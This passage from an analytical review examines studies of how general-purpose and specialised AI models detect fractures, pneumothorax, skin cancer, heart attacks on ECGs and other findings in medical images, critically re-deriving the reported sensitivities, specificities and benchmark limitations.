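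The researchers conclude that all five models fall short of specialised classifiers, for which earlier studies report an AUC above 0.79. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a classifier gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. But ChatGPT 5.2's sensitivity and specificity for any lesion imply an AUC of at least 0.80, if its curve has the usual shape. The earlier studies also used different images and often a different task, so the comparison is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion. The study also had no radiologist read these X-rays.

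The models might have done better with at least two views, which radiologists usually have, or if the prompt had allowed written reasoning. But half the X-rays in the test showed tumours, which makes positive answers look more reliable than they would be in practice. If one X-ray in 100 showed a tumour, only about one in 13 of ChatGPT 5.2's positive answers would be right.

### Fractures

The fracture studies make better comparisons but test older models. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. Expert radiologists had marked the fractures. The researchers also trained a specialised classifier on X-rays from 5,091 other children at the same hospital.

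The classifier had 75% sensitivity and 89% specificity, while the multimodal models were close to guessing. GPT-4o reported a fracture in 85% of the children who had one and 86% of those who did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 29% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 40% and 69%. The classifier was trained on images from the same hospital, so its lead might shrink elsewhere, but models this close to chance would be of little use at any hospital.

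The classifier did better on obvious fractures, detecting 96% of displaced or complete fractures and 72% of buckle fractures, in which the bone bulges slightly without breaking through. GPT-4o's sensitivity stayed near 85% for every type, as one would expect from a model that answers "yes" most of the time whatever the image shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed three quarters of the displaced fractures. Among the frontier models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro did somewhat better on displaced fractures than on other types, detecting 56% of them.

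The models also had to draw a box around each fracture. Haupt and colleagues compared each box with the radiologists' box by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. All three models averaged below 0.1. Many of their boxes lay on growth plates, the bands of cartilage where a child's bones lengthen, which can look like fractures. So even when a model correctly answered "yes", it seldom marked the correct location.

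*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in Detecting Acute Knee Fractures* (Konukoglu, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors on knee X-rays from 252 adults. Each patient also had a CT scan of the knee on the same day, which the study used to establish that 58 had a fracture. The models and doctors were given two X-ray views and the patient's age, sex and recent injury.

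| Reader | Fractures found (of 58) | False alarms (of 194) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 45 | 7 |
| Emergency physician | 24 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 22 | 35 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 4 |

ChatGPT-4o found nearly as many fractures as the emergency physician but raised five times as many false alarms. ChatGPT-4.5 had an accuracy of 77%, the same as answering "no fracture" for every patient would give. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the text reports a sensitivity of 10%, but the counts above give 16% and also match the published AUC, so the 10% figure is probably wrong.

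These patients were harder than average to diagnose, because doctors often order a CT scan when the X-ray leaves doubt. Some of the fractures may not have been visible on the X-rays, which could explain part of the radiologist's 13 misses. This affects every reader's sensitivity, but not the gap between the radiologist and the models.

Newer models may do much better on fractures, though no study of this size has shown it yet. Sharma and colleagues report that all seven of the more recent systems in ClinEdge missed the same second fracture on a hip X-ray, but that was one case chosen for being difficult.

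### Chest X-rays

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse partly or fully. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 10,675 chest X-rays. Radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax in 2,379 of them. The models had to answer 1 or 0. All three had a specificity above 90%, but sensitivity ranged from 16% to 36% across models and sizes of pneumothorax.

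Size mattered less than one might expect, as the models missed most large findings as well as most small ones. They detected 17 to 20% of small findings (less than 1% of the image) and 19 to 36% of large ones (more than 3.3%).

The researchers' figures only weakly support their suggestion that such models could help confirm a pneumothorax, though not rule one out. Gemini 2 Pro, the most accurate of the three, had an overall accuracy of 79%, while answering "no" every time would have been 78% accurate. Its specificity was 95%. Since 22% of patients had a pneumothorax, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 23%, and little more than half of the model's positive answers would be right.

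The researchers cite earlier work in which specialised classifiers reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from several outside hospitals, and a study of 200 patients in which ChatGPT had 77% sensitivity and 89% specificity. The two ChatGPT results are hard to reconcile. Differences in images, prompts or model versions could all contribute, so neither result should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

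Lung nodules, which can be early cancers, are also hard to find. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six vision-language models on 247 X-rays. The best, LLaVA-Rad, found 27% of the nodules, and another found one of 154. LLaVA-Rad was built for radiology, so its result isn't direct evidence about frontier models, but it suggests that training on chest X-rays and their reports is not enough to make a model good at finding nodules.

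Models can look better on tests that mix many chest findings. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-26B scored 69%, while three human readers scored between 59% and 81%. However, models can get part of such a score without using the image.

### CT and MRI volumes

A model can fail on a CT or MRI scan because it was never given the slice that shows the problem. In *MedScribe*, Orlando, Papotti and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma 1.5 on chest CT scans, giving them 16, 32, 64 or 128 slices, and both models did best with 128. The earlier finding in *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* that three slices could beat 20 may not conflict with this, because those 20 slices shared a single picture, whereas *MedScribe* used a separate image for each slice. More slices probably help as long as each one keeps its resolution.

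Orlando and colleagues then compared these models, at 128 slices, with their own system on 1,304 scans. A small language model that cannot see images runs separate programs that outline and measure the organs, fluid and nodules. It then looks up sentences from the reports of patients with similar measurements and writes a report. A classifier checked all the reports for 18 findings, using the hospital's original reports as the reference. The system did better on average than Gemini 2.5 Flash, MedGemma and two other models. It was also better at naming the side of a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the 302 scans where the original report gave the side. Confusing left and right is a basic error, and the fluid on these scans was usually easy to see.

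The measurements alone were not enough for the system to produce a reliable report. It also had example sentences from about 20,000 scans in the same collection, and without them its precision, the share of reported findings that were really there, was only 18%. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that multimodal models reason well enough and lack only accurate measurements.

Specialised CT models have also outscored small general-purpose ones. *OmniCT* (2026) presents a model that scored 79.8 on questions about single slices and 77.6 on those about whole volumes, ahead of GPT-5-mini on both. The model's own developers ran the test, and the slice and volume questions differed, so the small gap between the two scores is weak evidence that volumes are almost as easy as slices.

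*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a study of hospital patients that included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 models, similarly reports that cases with many images, typically from more than one CT or MRI scan, were no harder to diagnose. But the models may have made many of these diagnoses from the rest of the patient's record, so this is weak evidence about how well they read the scans.

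None of these studies reports a frontier model's sensitivity and specificity on complete MRI examinations. Radiology's Last Exam had only 13 MRI cases, and the Japanese board examination supplied selected images and a list of possible answers.

A single striking example proves very little about how often a model fails, even where large tests are lacking. If a model misreads one image chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on similar images runs from 2.5% to 100%. Showing the same image to five models doesn't solve the problem, because the results still depend on that image's peculiarities. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 did better than GPT-5 on the Dandy-Walker MRI from Radiology's Last Exam, but over all 50 cases it scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 30%.

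### Ultrasound

Ultrasound is harder to test than X-ray because the person holding the probe decides what appears in the picture, and a model that receives only a saved frame can't get another angle. The largest recent test, *UltraG-Bench* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't test diagnosis. It combined 40 public datasets into 138,832 images of 13 parts of the body, including the heart, liver, breast and fetus. Models had to outline a named structure, answer questions and mark the region that supported the answer, or write a description with each statement tied to a region.

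The 14 models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5, were much better at giving the right answer than at marking the right region. They may have answered without locating the structure, or they may have located it but been unable to draw it, since general-purpose models mostly produce text and are rarely asked for an exact outline. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Zhu and colleagues also combined a multimodal model with UltraSAM3, a program that outlines structures in ultrasound images. The model selects what to look for, UltraSAM3 outlines it, and the model answers using the outline. This improved both the outlines and the answers. But GPT-5.5 had written the questions from the reference outlines, and they covered things like the position and number of structures. An accurate outline therefore supplies much of the answer, and the gain might not carry over to questions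 such as whether a lump is cancerous.

*Towards Real-World Ultrasound Understanding* (2026) lists several specialised models for ultrasound of the heart and the fetus. How frontier models compare with them at diagnosis is still unknown.

### Rare diseases

Rare diseases are hard for a different reason, which is that a model may have been trained on few images of them or none. In *MMRareBench*, Ning, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 1,756 questions with 7,958 images from published case reports on 403 rare diseases. They removed the diagnosis and image captions from the diagnostic cases but kept the patient's history. They tested 23 models on diagnosis, treatment planning, choosing the next examination, and cross-image evidence alignment. In this last task, the model receives images of at least two types, such as a scan and a tissue slide, and must describe the findings in each and explain how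 they relate.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 had the highest diagnostic scores, at 76.6 and 75.9 out of 100. A wrong diagnosis could earn at most 20% of the marks, so GPT-5 must have named the exact disease in at least 70% of cases. It did so in only 30% of cases in Radiology's Last Exam, where it had the image but no history. The two sets contain different diseases, but the contrast suggests that rarity alone does not stop a frontier model from diagnosing a disease when the text describes the patient well. The case reports were public, though, so the models may have trained on some of them.

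The leading models were weakest at treatment planning, where the top score was 49.2, also from GPT-5. GPT-5 led on relating findings across images, with 70.8. GPT-4o scored 62.5 on diagnosis but only 15.6 on relating images, so a model with a good diagnostic score may still be poor at combining evidence from several images.

The gap was widest for models with extra medical training. Hulu-Med-14B, the best of them at diagnosis, scored 52.0, six points behind Qwen3-VL-235B, the best general-purpose open model. On relating images, no medical model scored above 27.3, while Qwen3-VL-235B scored 56.6. Ning and colleagues suggest that medical training devotes a small model's limited capacity to recognising common conditions, which weakens its ability to combine images. They call this capacity dilution.

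Size is an obvious alternative explanation, since Qwen3-VL-235B is many times larger than any of the medical models. Comparing Lingshu with Qwen2.5-VL is fairer, because Lingshu is a medical model built on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL, and the test included both at two matching sizes.

| Model | Diagnosis | Relating images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (general) | 46.9 | 21.2 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 49.8 | 8.7 |
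| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general) | 33.7 | 5.5 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 37.9 | 4.0 |

At both sizes, the medical version is slightly better at diagnosis and worse at relating images, which fits the proposed effect. The loss is large only for the bigger model, perhaps because the smaller one was already poor at relating images. These results don't establish that limited capacity is the cause, because the medical training might have contained few tasks with several images. In that case, adding such tasks would solve the problem without a larger model.

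The scores also warrant some caution. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions and reference answers, and Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the models under test, graded the responses. No doctors took the test, and without a text-only baseline it is unclear how much the images contributed to the diagnoses.

### Possible causes

**Small or faint findings.** The evidence comes from comparing different patients. Larger pneumothoraces were somewhat easier for the models, but the severity of a wrist fracture made little difference to two of the three. Small size may contribute to errors, but it can't explain why these models missed large, obvious findings. Inserting the same lesion into the same X-ray at several sizes and levels of contrast could isolate the effect.

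**Loss of resolution.** Konukoglu and colleagues suspect that converting the knee X-rays to JPEG removed faint fracture lines, but they did not test this. The wrist study provides some evidence that lost resolution is not the main cause of the models' failures. Its specialised classifier worked with images reduced to 299 by 299 pixels, while the multimodal models received the full-size originals. The small images evidently contained enough detail to detect most fractures. Unless their own software shrank the images even further, the multimodal models failed to use detail they had. Haupt and colleagues attribute the misplaced boxes to a structural limitation of current vision encoders, but this is conjecture because they could not examine or alter the encoders.

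**Showing volumes as slices** is the cause of errors with the best experimental support. Researchers changed the number or arrangement of slices while keeping the model and the task the same, and both changes affected the scores. This cause cannot explain errors on ordinary X-rays.

**Several findings in one image.** ClinEdge suggests that models stop after the first abnormality. Its researchers did not confirm this by showing models the same fracture with and without a second injury. Stopping early also cannot fully explain the missed findings, because the models in the pneumothorax study missed the one finding they were prompted to look for.

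**Comparison with earlier scans.** Radiologists often judge a finding by whether it has grown or changed. The bone, wrist, knee and pneumothorax studies gave the models only one examination per patient, so they can't show how much an earlier scan would help, or whether the models would use it correctly.

The rare-disease benchmark MMRareBench has no matching set of common diseases, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of rarity from the difficulty of the cases. Models also failed on wrist fractures and pneumothorax, which are common. A lack of suitable training images could explain the failures on both rare and common conditions, but outsiders can't check this.

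### Best recent results

The studies of wrist fractures, knee fractures and pneumothorax tested only older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chest CT study included only one general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also from 2025. The bone-lesion, ultrasound and rare-disease tests included newer models. None of the studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so the figures below may understate what the newest models can do. Where one model had higher sensitivity and another had higher specificity, the table lists the model with the better balance of the two.

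| Image type | Task | Best recent result | Comparison | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone X-ray | Detect a lesion | ChatGPT 5.2: 69% sensitivity, 92% specificity | None on the same images | May 2026 |
| Children's wrist X-ray | Detect a fracture | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 40% sensitivity, 69% specificity | Specialised classifier: 75% and 89% (Haupt and colleagues) | June 2026 |
| Knee X-ray | Detect a fracture | ChatGPT-4o: 38% sensitivity, 82% specificity | Radiologist: 78% and 96% (Konukoglu and colleagues) | May 2026 |
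| Chest X-ray | Detect a pneumothorax | Gemini 2 Pro: 79% accuracy | Always answering "no": 78% | February 2026 |
| Chest CT volume | Report 18 findings | Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, best with 128 slices | Language model with measuring tools did better (Orlando and colleagues) | May 2026 |
| Ultrasound | Name and outline structures | Answers much better than outlines | Adding an outlining program improved both (Zhu and colleagues) | September 2026 |
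| Mixed images with history | Diagnose a rare disease | Gemini 3 Flash: 76.6 out of 100 | Best medical model: 52.0 (Ning and colleagues) | 2026 |
| Two or more image types with history | Relate findings across images | GPT-5: 70.8 out of 100 | Best medical model: 27.3 (Ning and colleagues) | 2026 |

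## Skin photographs, eye images, tissue slides and heart tracings

X-ray machines and scanners produce images under fairly standard conditions, but conditions vary more outside radiology. A skin photograph may come from a phone in poor light, a tissue slide can hold thousands of times more pixels than a model accepts, and a heart tracing is a graph whose meaning depends on distances of a millimetre or less. General-purpose models have trouble with all of these. But some of the best evidence in their favour also comes from outside radiology, in a study where a Google system diagnosed simulated patients more accurately than primary care physicians did.

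### Skin cancer and skin tone

Dermatologists judge a skin lesion by its colour, border, surface and position on the body, but the colour in a photograph also depends on the light, the camera and the surrounding skin. Inflammation that looks red on pale skin can look purple or brown on dark skin, so a model that learned mostly from pale skin may not recognise it. Dermoscopy, in which a doctor holds a lit magnifying lens against the skin, removes some of this variation and reveals structures below the surface. Patients at home usually have only an ordinary photograph.

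Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, tested GPT-5.2 on 460 lesions with a diagnosis from tissue examination, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups. Half of the lesions were malignant. The model listed its three most likely diagnoses and, in a separate task, called each lesion malignant or benign. These are its results from dermoscopic images alone:

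| Skin tone | Correct diagnosis among the three | Correctly called malignant or benign |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 70% | 63% |
| Second darkest | 67% | 66% |
| Middle | 62% | 53% |
| Second lightest | 63% | 41% |
| Lightest | 66% | 55% |

GPT-5.2 did no worse on darker skin and, if anything, did better. Frederickson and colleagues report no significant differences between groups in F1 score, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 66% and 41% (p ≈ 0.0005 on a standard test). The groups were not matched by diagnosis, so the lesions in the darker groups may have been easier to diagnose. The two darkest skin-tone classes in the source collection, which the researchers merged, held only 111 of 5,240 lesions.

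The larger problem is that GPT-5.2 did poorly on every skin tone. It detected 57% of the malignant lesions with a specificity of 55%, which gives a d′ of about 0.3, barely better than guessing. Adding an ordinary close-up photograph raised its accuracy only from 56% to 61%. Yet the published figures imply that its list of three possible diagnoses included the correct one for 87% of the malignant lesions. The model could often list the right cancer but could not reliably decide whether the lesion was cancer. Frederickson and colleagues place its performance below the range other studies report for dermatologists.

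In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) gave 656 ordinary photographs of biopsied lesions, 171 of them malignant, to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for three diagnoses. Gemini was more accurate overall, but it did worse on cancers in the darkest of three skin-tone groups than in the other two. The darkest group had only 48 cancers, and the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

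It is therefore unclear whether current models generally do worse on dark skin. The two studies used different models and types of image, and the controlled light of dermoscopy may reduce the effect of skin tone. Specialised models have not resolved this either. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that SkinGPT-R1, a skin model designed to reduce such gaps, scored 41% for the skin-tone group on which it did worst.

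Bhagwat and colleagues also found many false alarms. If a cancer anywhere on the list of three possible diagnoses counts as a positive answer, ChatGPT's specificity was 42.5% and Gemini's was 22.9%. This is a strict measure, because a careful dermatologist who had to name three possibilities might include a cancer too. Doctors had presumably found these lesions suspicious enough to biopsy, so specificity on ordinary moles could be higher.

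The study mainly tested how stating the patient's skin type in the prompt affects diagnosis, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The correct label did not improve accuracy, but a label from the opposite end of the scale made ChatGPT omit the correct cancer more often. The published odds ratio of 5.0 and p value of 0.043 correspond to 10 cancers that dropped off its list and 2 that joined it, out of 97. Gemini showed no such shift. The ChatGPT result suggests that one wrong phrase in a prompt can change a diagnosis when the image stays the same, but it needs repeating because the p value is not corrected for multiple tests.

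### Skin photographs from hospital consultations

Public collections of skin photographs mostly contain tidy pictures of one lesion. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 46,405 photographs from 5,811 cases that other doctors had referred to hospital dermatologists. The reference standard was the dermatologists' list of likely diagnoses, not a biopsy. Another language model decided whether the answers matched that list, and its decisions agreed well with those of three dermatologists on a subset of cases.

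GPT-4.1, the only commercial model tested and now an old one, included the correct diagnosis in its top three for 32% to 49% of cases from three public collections. On the hospital photographs, it did so for 25% of cases, and the best open model, MedGemma-4B, did so for 13%. Part of the drop may be due to more severe cases rather than the photographs themselves. In the hospital set, 44% of cases were severe, compared with about 19% in the public collections, and most of the models were less accurate on severe cases.

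Adding the referring doctor's notes raised GPT-4.1's score to 39%. It scored 47% when the notes suggested a diagnosis and 32% when they did not, so some of the gain may have come from repeating the doctor's suggestion. When the notes suggested no diagnosis, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.5% of the cases it had got wrong from the images alone, but gave wrong answers to 33% of those it had got right. It had started with far more wrong answers than right ones, so in every 100 cases it corrected about 16 and newly missed about 8. Some of these changes are probably run-to-run variation.

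GPT-4.1 also struggled with urgent cases, recognising only 36% of the severe cases as severe from the photographs alone. With notes, this rose to between 55% and 65%.

Jiang and colleagues attribute most wrong diagnoses to missed or misread visual features rather than faulty reasoning. Dermatologists in their study reviewed explanations from several open models and found that the models described the skin much more specifically when their answers were correct. On the hospital cases, MedGemma's explanations scored above 4 for specificity when its diagnosis was right and just over 1 when it was wrong. This difference is consistent with the proposed cause but doesn't prove it, since a description may seem more specific to a reader who can see that the diagnosis is correct. The dermatologists did not review GPT-4.1's explanations, so the finding may not apply to frontier models.

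Direct comparisons with dermatologists are less common. In *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis*, three dermatologists distinguished psoriasis from similar-looking conditions in every photograph. ChatGPT-5 was the best of four models but did not match them. Answers were checked against the diagnosis of a dermatologist who had seen the patient in person. The three dermatologists' perfect scores suggest that the photographs were clear, so the models' errors are harder to excuse than errors on ambiguous lesions. Models also make many errors on basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology* describes a test with 772 images in which the best accuracies of ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from about 50% to 75%, depending on the model and type of image.

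### Retinal photographs and optical coherence tomography

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including its blood vessels. One of the earliest signs of diabetic damage is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that appears as a red dot. A typical photograph spans about 13 mm of retina. If it reaches the model at 1,600 pixels across, each pixel covers about 8 micrometres, so a microaneurysm of 25 to 100 micrometres is only 3 to 12 pixels wide. It would fill a small part of one of the 32-pixel patches that OpenAI's models use. A model might therefore recognise advanced disease, with large bleeds and scars, but miss the early stage that screening is meant to find.

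To check an eye image for glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, a model has to estimate a proportion and not just detect an object. It must compare the size of the pale cup in the centre of the optic disc with that of the whole disc, and a large cup can be either a sign of disease or normal for that person.

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to produce cross-sections of the retina, which is a fraction of a millimetre thick. The reader has to tell its layers apart and see whether fluid lies within or beneath the retina, because the fluid's location helps to identify the disease. As with CT, a full scan consists of many cross-sections, and someone has to choose which to upload.

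As with wrist fractures and ultrasound, a model could give the right answer about an OCT image without locating the abnormality. *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by examining grounding, the link between an answer and the relevant part of the image. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand OCT?* (2026) also focuses on OCT, while *LMOD+* (2025) covers ophthalmology more broadly. Such tests would be most useful to a patient deciding whether to trust a reading if they reported results for early and advanced disease separately and had eye specialists read the same images.

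### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many diseases, including most cancers, from thin slices of stained tissue. They first scan the slide at low magnification for suspicious areas, then zoom in to examine the cells. A model can therefore fail by looking at the wrong region or by misinterpreting the right one.

Tissue slides are so large that choosing a region is unavoidable. A slide scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, or 10 billion pixels in total. If software shrinks it to 1,600 by 1,600, each pixel covers about 16 micrometres, which is wider than most cell nuclei. The smaller image still shows the general layout of the tissue, but not the shape of a nucleus or whether a cell is dividing. Covering the whole slide at full resolution would take about 3,900 images of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels.

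*PathNavigate* (2026) includes a test of models on such reduced images, or thumbnails. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the much older GPT-4o on all seven measures, but only by 0.4 to 3.9 points. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model, beat GPT-5.4 on five of the seven. GPT-5.4's gain over GPT-4o may be small because thumbnails lack the necessary detail, but MedGemma's lead shows that GPT-5.4 did not extract all the information they contained.

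Letting the model choose where to zoom in works better. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) presents GIANT, a method that lets a general-purpose model move around a slide step by step without extra training. The researchers report that GPT-5 with GIANT outperformed specialised pathology chat models on a variety of tasks. This is a good result for a general model, but the comparison was with other chat models, and a classifier built for one cancer would probably be harder to beat.

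The researchers also tested GIANT's choice of regions separately. Pathologists compared GIANT's regions with random ones from the same slide, without knowing which were which. They preferred GIANT's regions in 24 of 50 cases and the random ones in 7, and found the two equally helpful in 19. The difference between 24 and 7 is unlikely to be chance. Some of the ties may come from slides where the disease is everywhere, so any region would do.

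A model may choose the right region of a slide and still misinterpret it. To measure interpretation alone, researchers could give the model regions that a pathologist has chosen. If its diagnoses improved a great deal, its main weakness would be finding the right regions, whereas little improvement would mean that it was failing to recognise what they show. This matters in practice because a pathologist could make up for a poor search by supplying the right images, but not for poor interpretation.

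### Heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from several directions, or leads. On standard paper, 1 mm across represents 0.04 seconds and 1 mm up represents 0.1 millivolts. A rise of 1 mm in one segment, if it appears in neighbouring leads, can be a sign of a heart attack. A ten-second tracing is 250 mm wide, so in an image 1,600 pixels wide, 1 mm covers about 6 pixels. The rise is large enough to see, but the model must measure it against the correct baseline and compare it across leads. Specialised programs often avoid part of this difficulty by working with the original electrical signal.

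*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* compared models and doctors on 36 ECGs. Twenty-four came from patients with a heart attack caused by a blocked coronary artery, confirmed by X-ray examination of the arteries. Five emergency specialists and five trainees (residents) read each tracing. Each model read it five times, except Queen of Hearts, a specialised network for this task, which read it once. The results below use the majority answer.

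| Reader | Blocked arteries found (of 24) | False alarms (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 23 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists | 16 | 1 |
| Emergency residents | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 13 | 1 |

ChatGPT 5.2 performed almost as well as the emergency specialists, finding three fewer blocked arteries and raising the same number of false alarms. With so few tracings, that difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro, like the residents, raised false alarms on half of the tracings without a blockage. The specialised network was clearly the most sensitive, missing only one blockage.

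But 13 of 24 is a poor detection rate for an emergency in which delay can destroy heart muscle. The specialists detected only 16, so these tracings were probably difficult, and cardiologists might have found more. The false alarm rates are also very uncertain because the comparison group had only 12 tracings. ChatGPT's single false alarm is consistent with a specificity anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

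GPT-4o, an older model, did much worse on a larger set. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, it classified 928 ECG images, 26% of them from patients with a heart attack. Its accuracy was 66%, lower than the 74% it would have reached by answering "no" every time. Its AUC was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The ChatGPT 5.2 study used different patients and defined the disease differently, so comparing the two results cannot show how much the models have improved.

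A single accuracy figure can also hide weak points in specialised ECG models. *ECG-GPT* (Yu and Qin, 2026) comments on one such model with a reported accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 across 26 conditions, but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.18 for acute heart attack. This measure is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct across different alarm thresholds, and guessing would score the same as the disease's frequency. A score of 0.18 may therefore be far better than guessing if few patients are having a heart attack, but most alarms would still be false at many thresholds.

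Children's ECGs are also difficult to interpret because the normal ECG changes as they grow. According to *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, readers must allow for this variation while distinguishing many disorders of rhythm and conduction. A model that applies adult limits could measure a child's tracing accurately and still reach the wrong diagnosis. The newest models in these ECG studies date from late 2025, so the results don't show what models released in 2026 can do.

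### AMIE and simulated consultations

All the tests above supply the image at the start. In a consultation, the doctor also has to decide whether to ask for one and what else to find out. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) tested this with AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations.

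AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, with software that guides the conversation. It keeps a summary of the patient, a changing list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information. It uses these to choose its next question, and may ask for a photograph or a better-lit one. When an image arrives, the system describes the important findings before using them. It then asks questions to check the leading diagnoses, presents its list of possible diagnoses and proposes next steps.

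The study used 105 scenarios involving phone photographs of skin conditions, ECG tracings, or clinical documents such as laboratory reports. Some of the patients were healthy. For half of the ECG and document scenarios, the researchers photographed the material on a computer screen to imitate the poor images that patients send. Patient actors (the paper gives their number as both 20 and 25) held two text chats for each scenario, one with AMIE and one with one of 19 primary care physicians, in random order. Three specialists rated each chat without being told who had conducted it.

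AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate overall than the physicians'. AMIE included the correct diagnosis in its top three in 80% of scenarios, compared with 68% for the physicians, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*. Specialists also rated AMIE higher on most aspects of handling the images, and did not find more invented image findings in its consultations than in the physicians'. Low-quality images reduced accuracy for both, but less for AMIE. These results suggest that general-purpose models can be useful with medical images, especially since Gemini 2.0 Flash is much older than today's frontier models.

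The advantage was statistically significant for clinical documents, which consist mostly of text and numbers, but not for skin photographs or ECGs taken separately. Saab and colleagues plausibly suggest that the smaller samples may be the reason, but the study does not establish that AMIE reads skin photographs or ECGs better than a primary care physician. It also did not compare AMIE's diagnoses with those of dermatologists or cardiologists.

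A separate automated test also found large differences between types of material. In this test, AMIE talked to a simulated patient, and another program checked its first diagnosis. The last column shows results for the same Gemini model without the software that guides the conversation.

| Material | AMIE | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 98% | 89% |
| Skin photographs, PAD-UFES-20 collection | 84% | 75% |
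| Skin photographs, SCIN collection | 54% | 49% |
| ECG tracings | 28% | 20% |

The guiding software helped with every type of image, but ECGs remained hard. Even AMIE's lists of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one for only 61% of the tracings. These scores may overstate the system's accuracy, because Gemini wrote the ECG patients' histories to fit the known diagnosis and also marked the results.

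Saab and colleagues argue that AMIE's success in the main study depended partly on the images, because its diagnoses were more accurate when specialists judged that it had used the image properly. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, since cases with easy-to-use images may also have been easier to diagnose. They showed that conversation and images together work better than images alone, but a text-only baseline would measure how much the images contributed.

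Simulation leaves out some of what makes real diagnosis difficult. The actors did not have the diseases, and the researchers wrote most of the histories to match images from public collections. These histories are likely to be more consistent than those of real patients, who may forget a symptom or photograph the wrong spot. Nobody could examine the patient, and the physicians had to work by text chat, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might have recognised AMIE by its style. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes work on consultations with sound and video, which could remove the limits of text chat, though not those of using actors.

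## Experiments that remove, cover or replace the image

Researchers can test whether a right answer came from the image by changing the image but not the question and checking whether the answer changes. The simplest change is to remove the image, which gives the text-only baseline that the AMIE study lacked. Other experiments cover part of the image or replace the whole image with a different one.

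The meaning of an unchanged answer depends on what the researchers changed. The table compares a model that ignores images with an ideal reader whose only information about the patient comes from the image and the question.

| Change | Model that ignores images | Ideal reader |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Same answer | Points out that the image is missing |
| Replace it with an image of a different disease | Same answer | New answer |
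| Replace it with another patient's image that shows the same finding | Same answer | Same answer |
| Cover the finding | Same answer | New answer or "cannot tell", unless other evidence remains visible |
| Cover a region without the finding | Same answer | Same answer |

Swapping in another patient's image with the same finding can't show whether a model uses the image, and neither can covering an irrelevant region, because the correct answer stays the same in both cases. Both tests are useful for checking whether a model's answers are stable, but an unchanged answer is not evidence that the model ignores the image.

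### Journal questions without their images

Topol (2026) announced on 26 June 2026 that *Nature Medicine* had published stress tests of frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5. Topol, one of the researchers, concluded that the models are not ready for medical use. A team at Microsoft and its collaborators conducted the study and had released a preprint in 2025.

GPT-5 correctly answered 80.9% of a set of questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* when given the images and 67.6% when given only the text. Guessing among the five options would get about 20% right, so GPT-5 scored about 48 points above guessing with the text alone, and the images added another 13.

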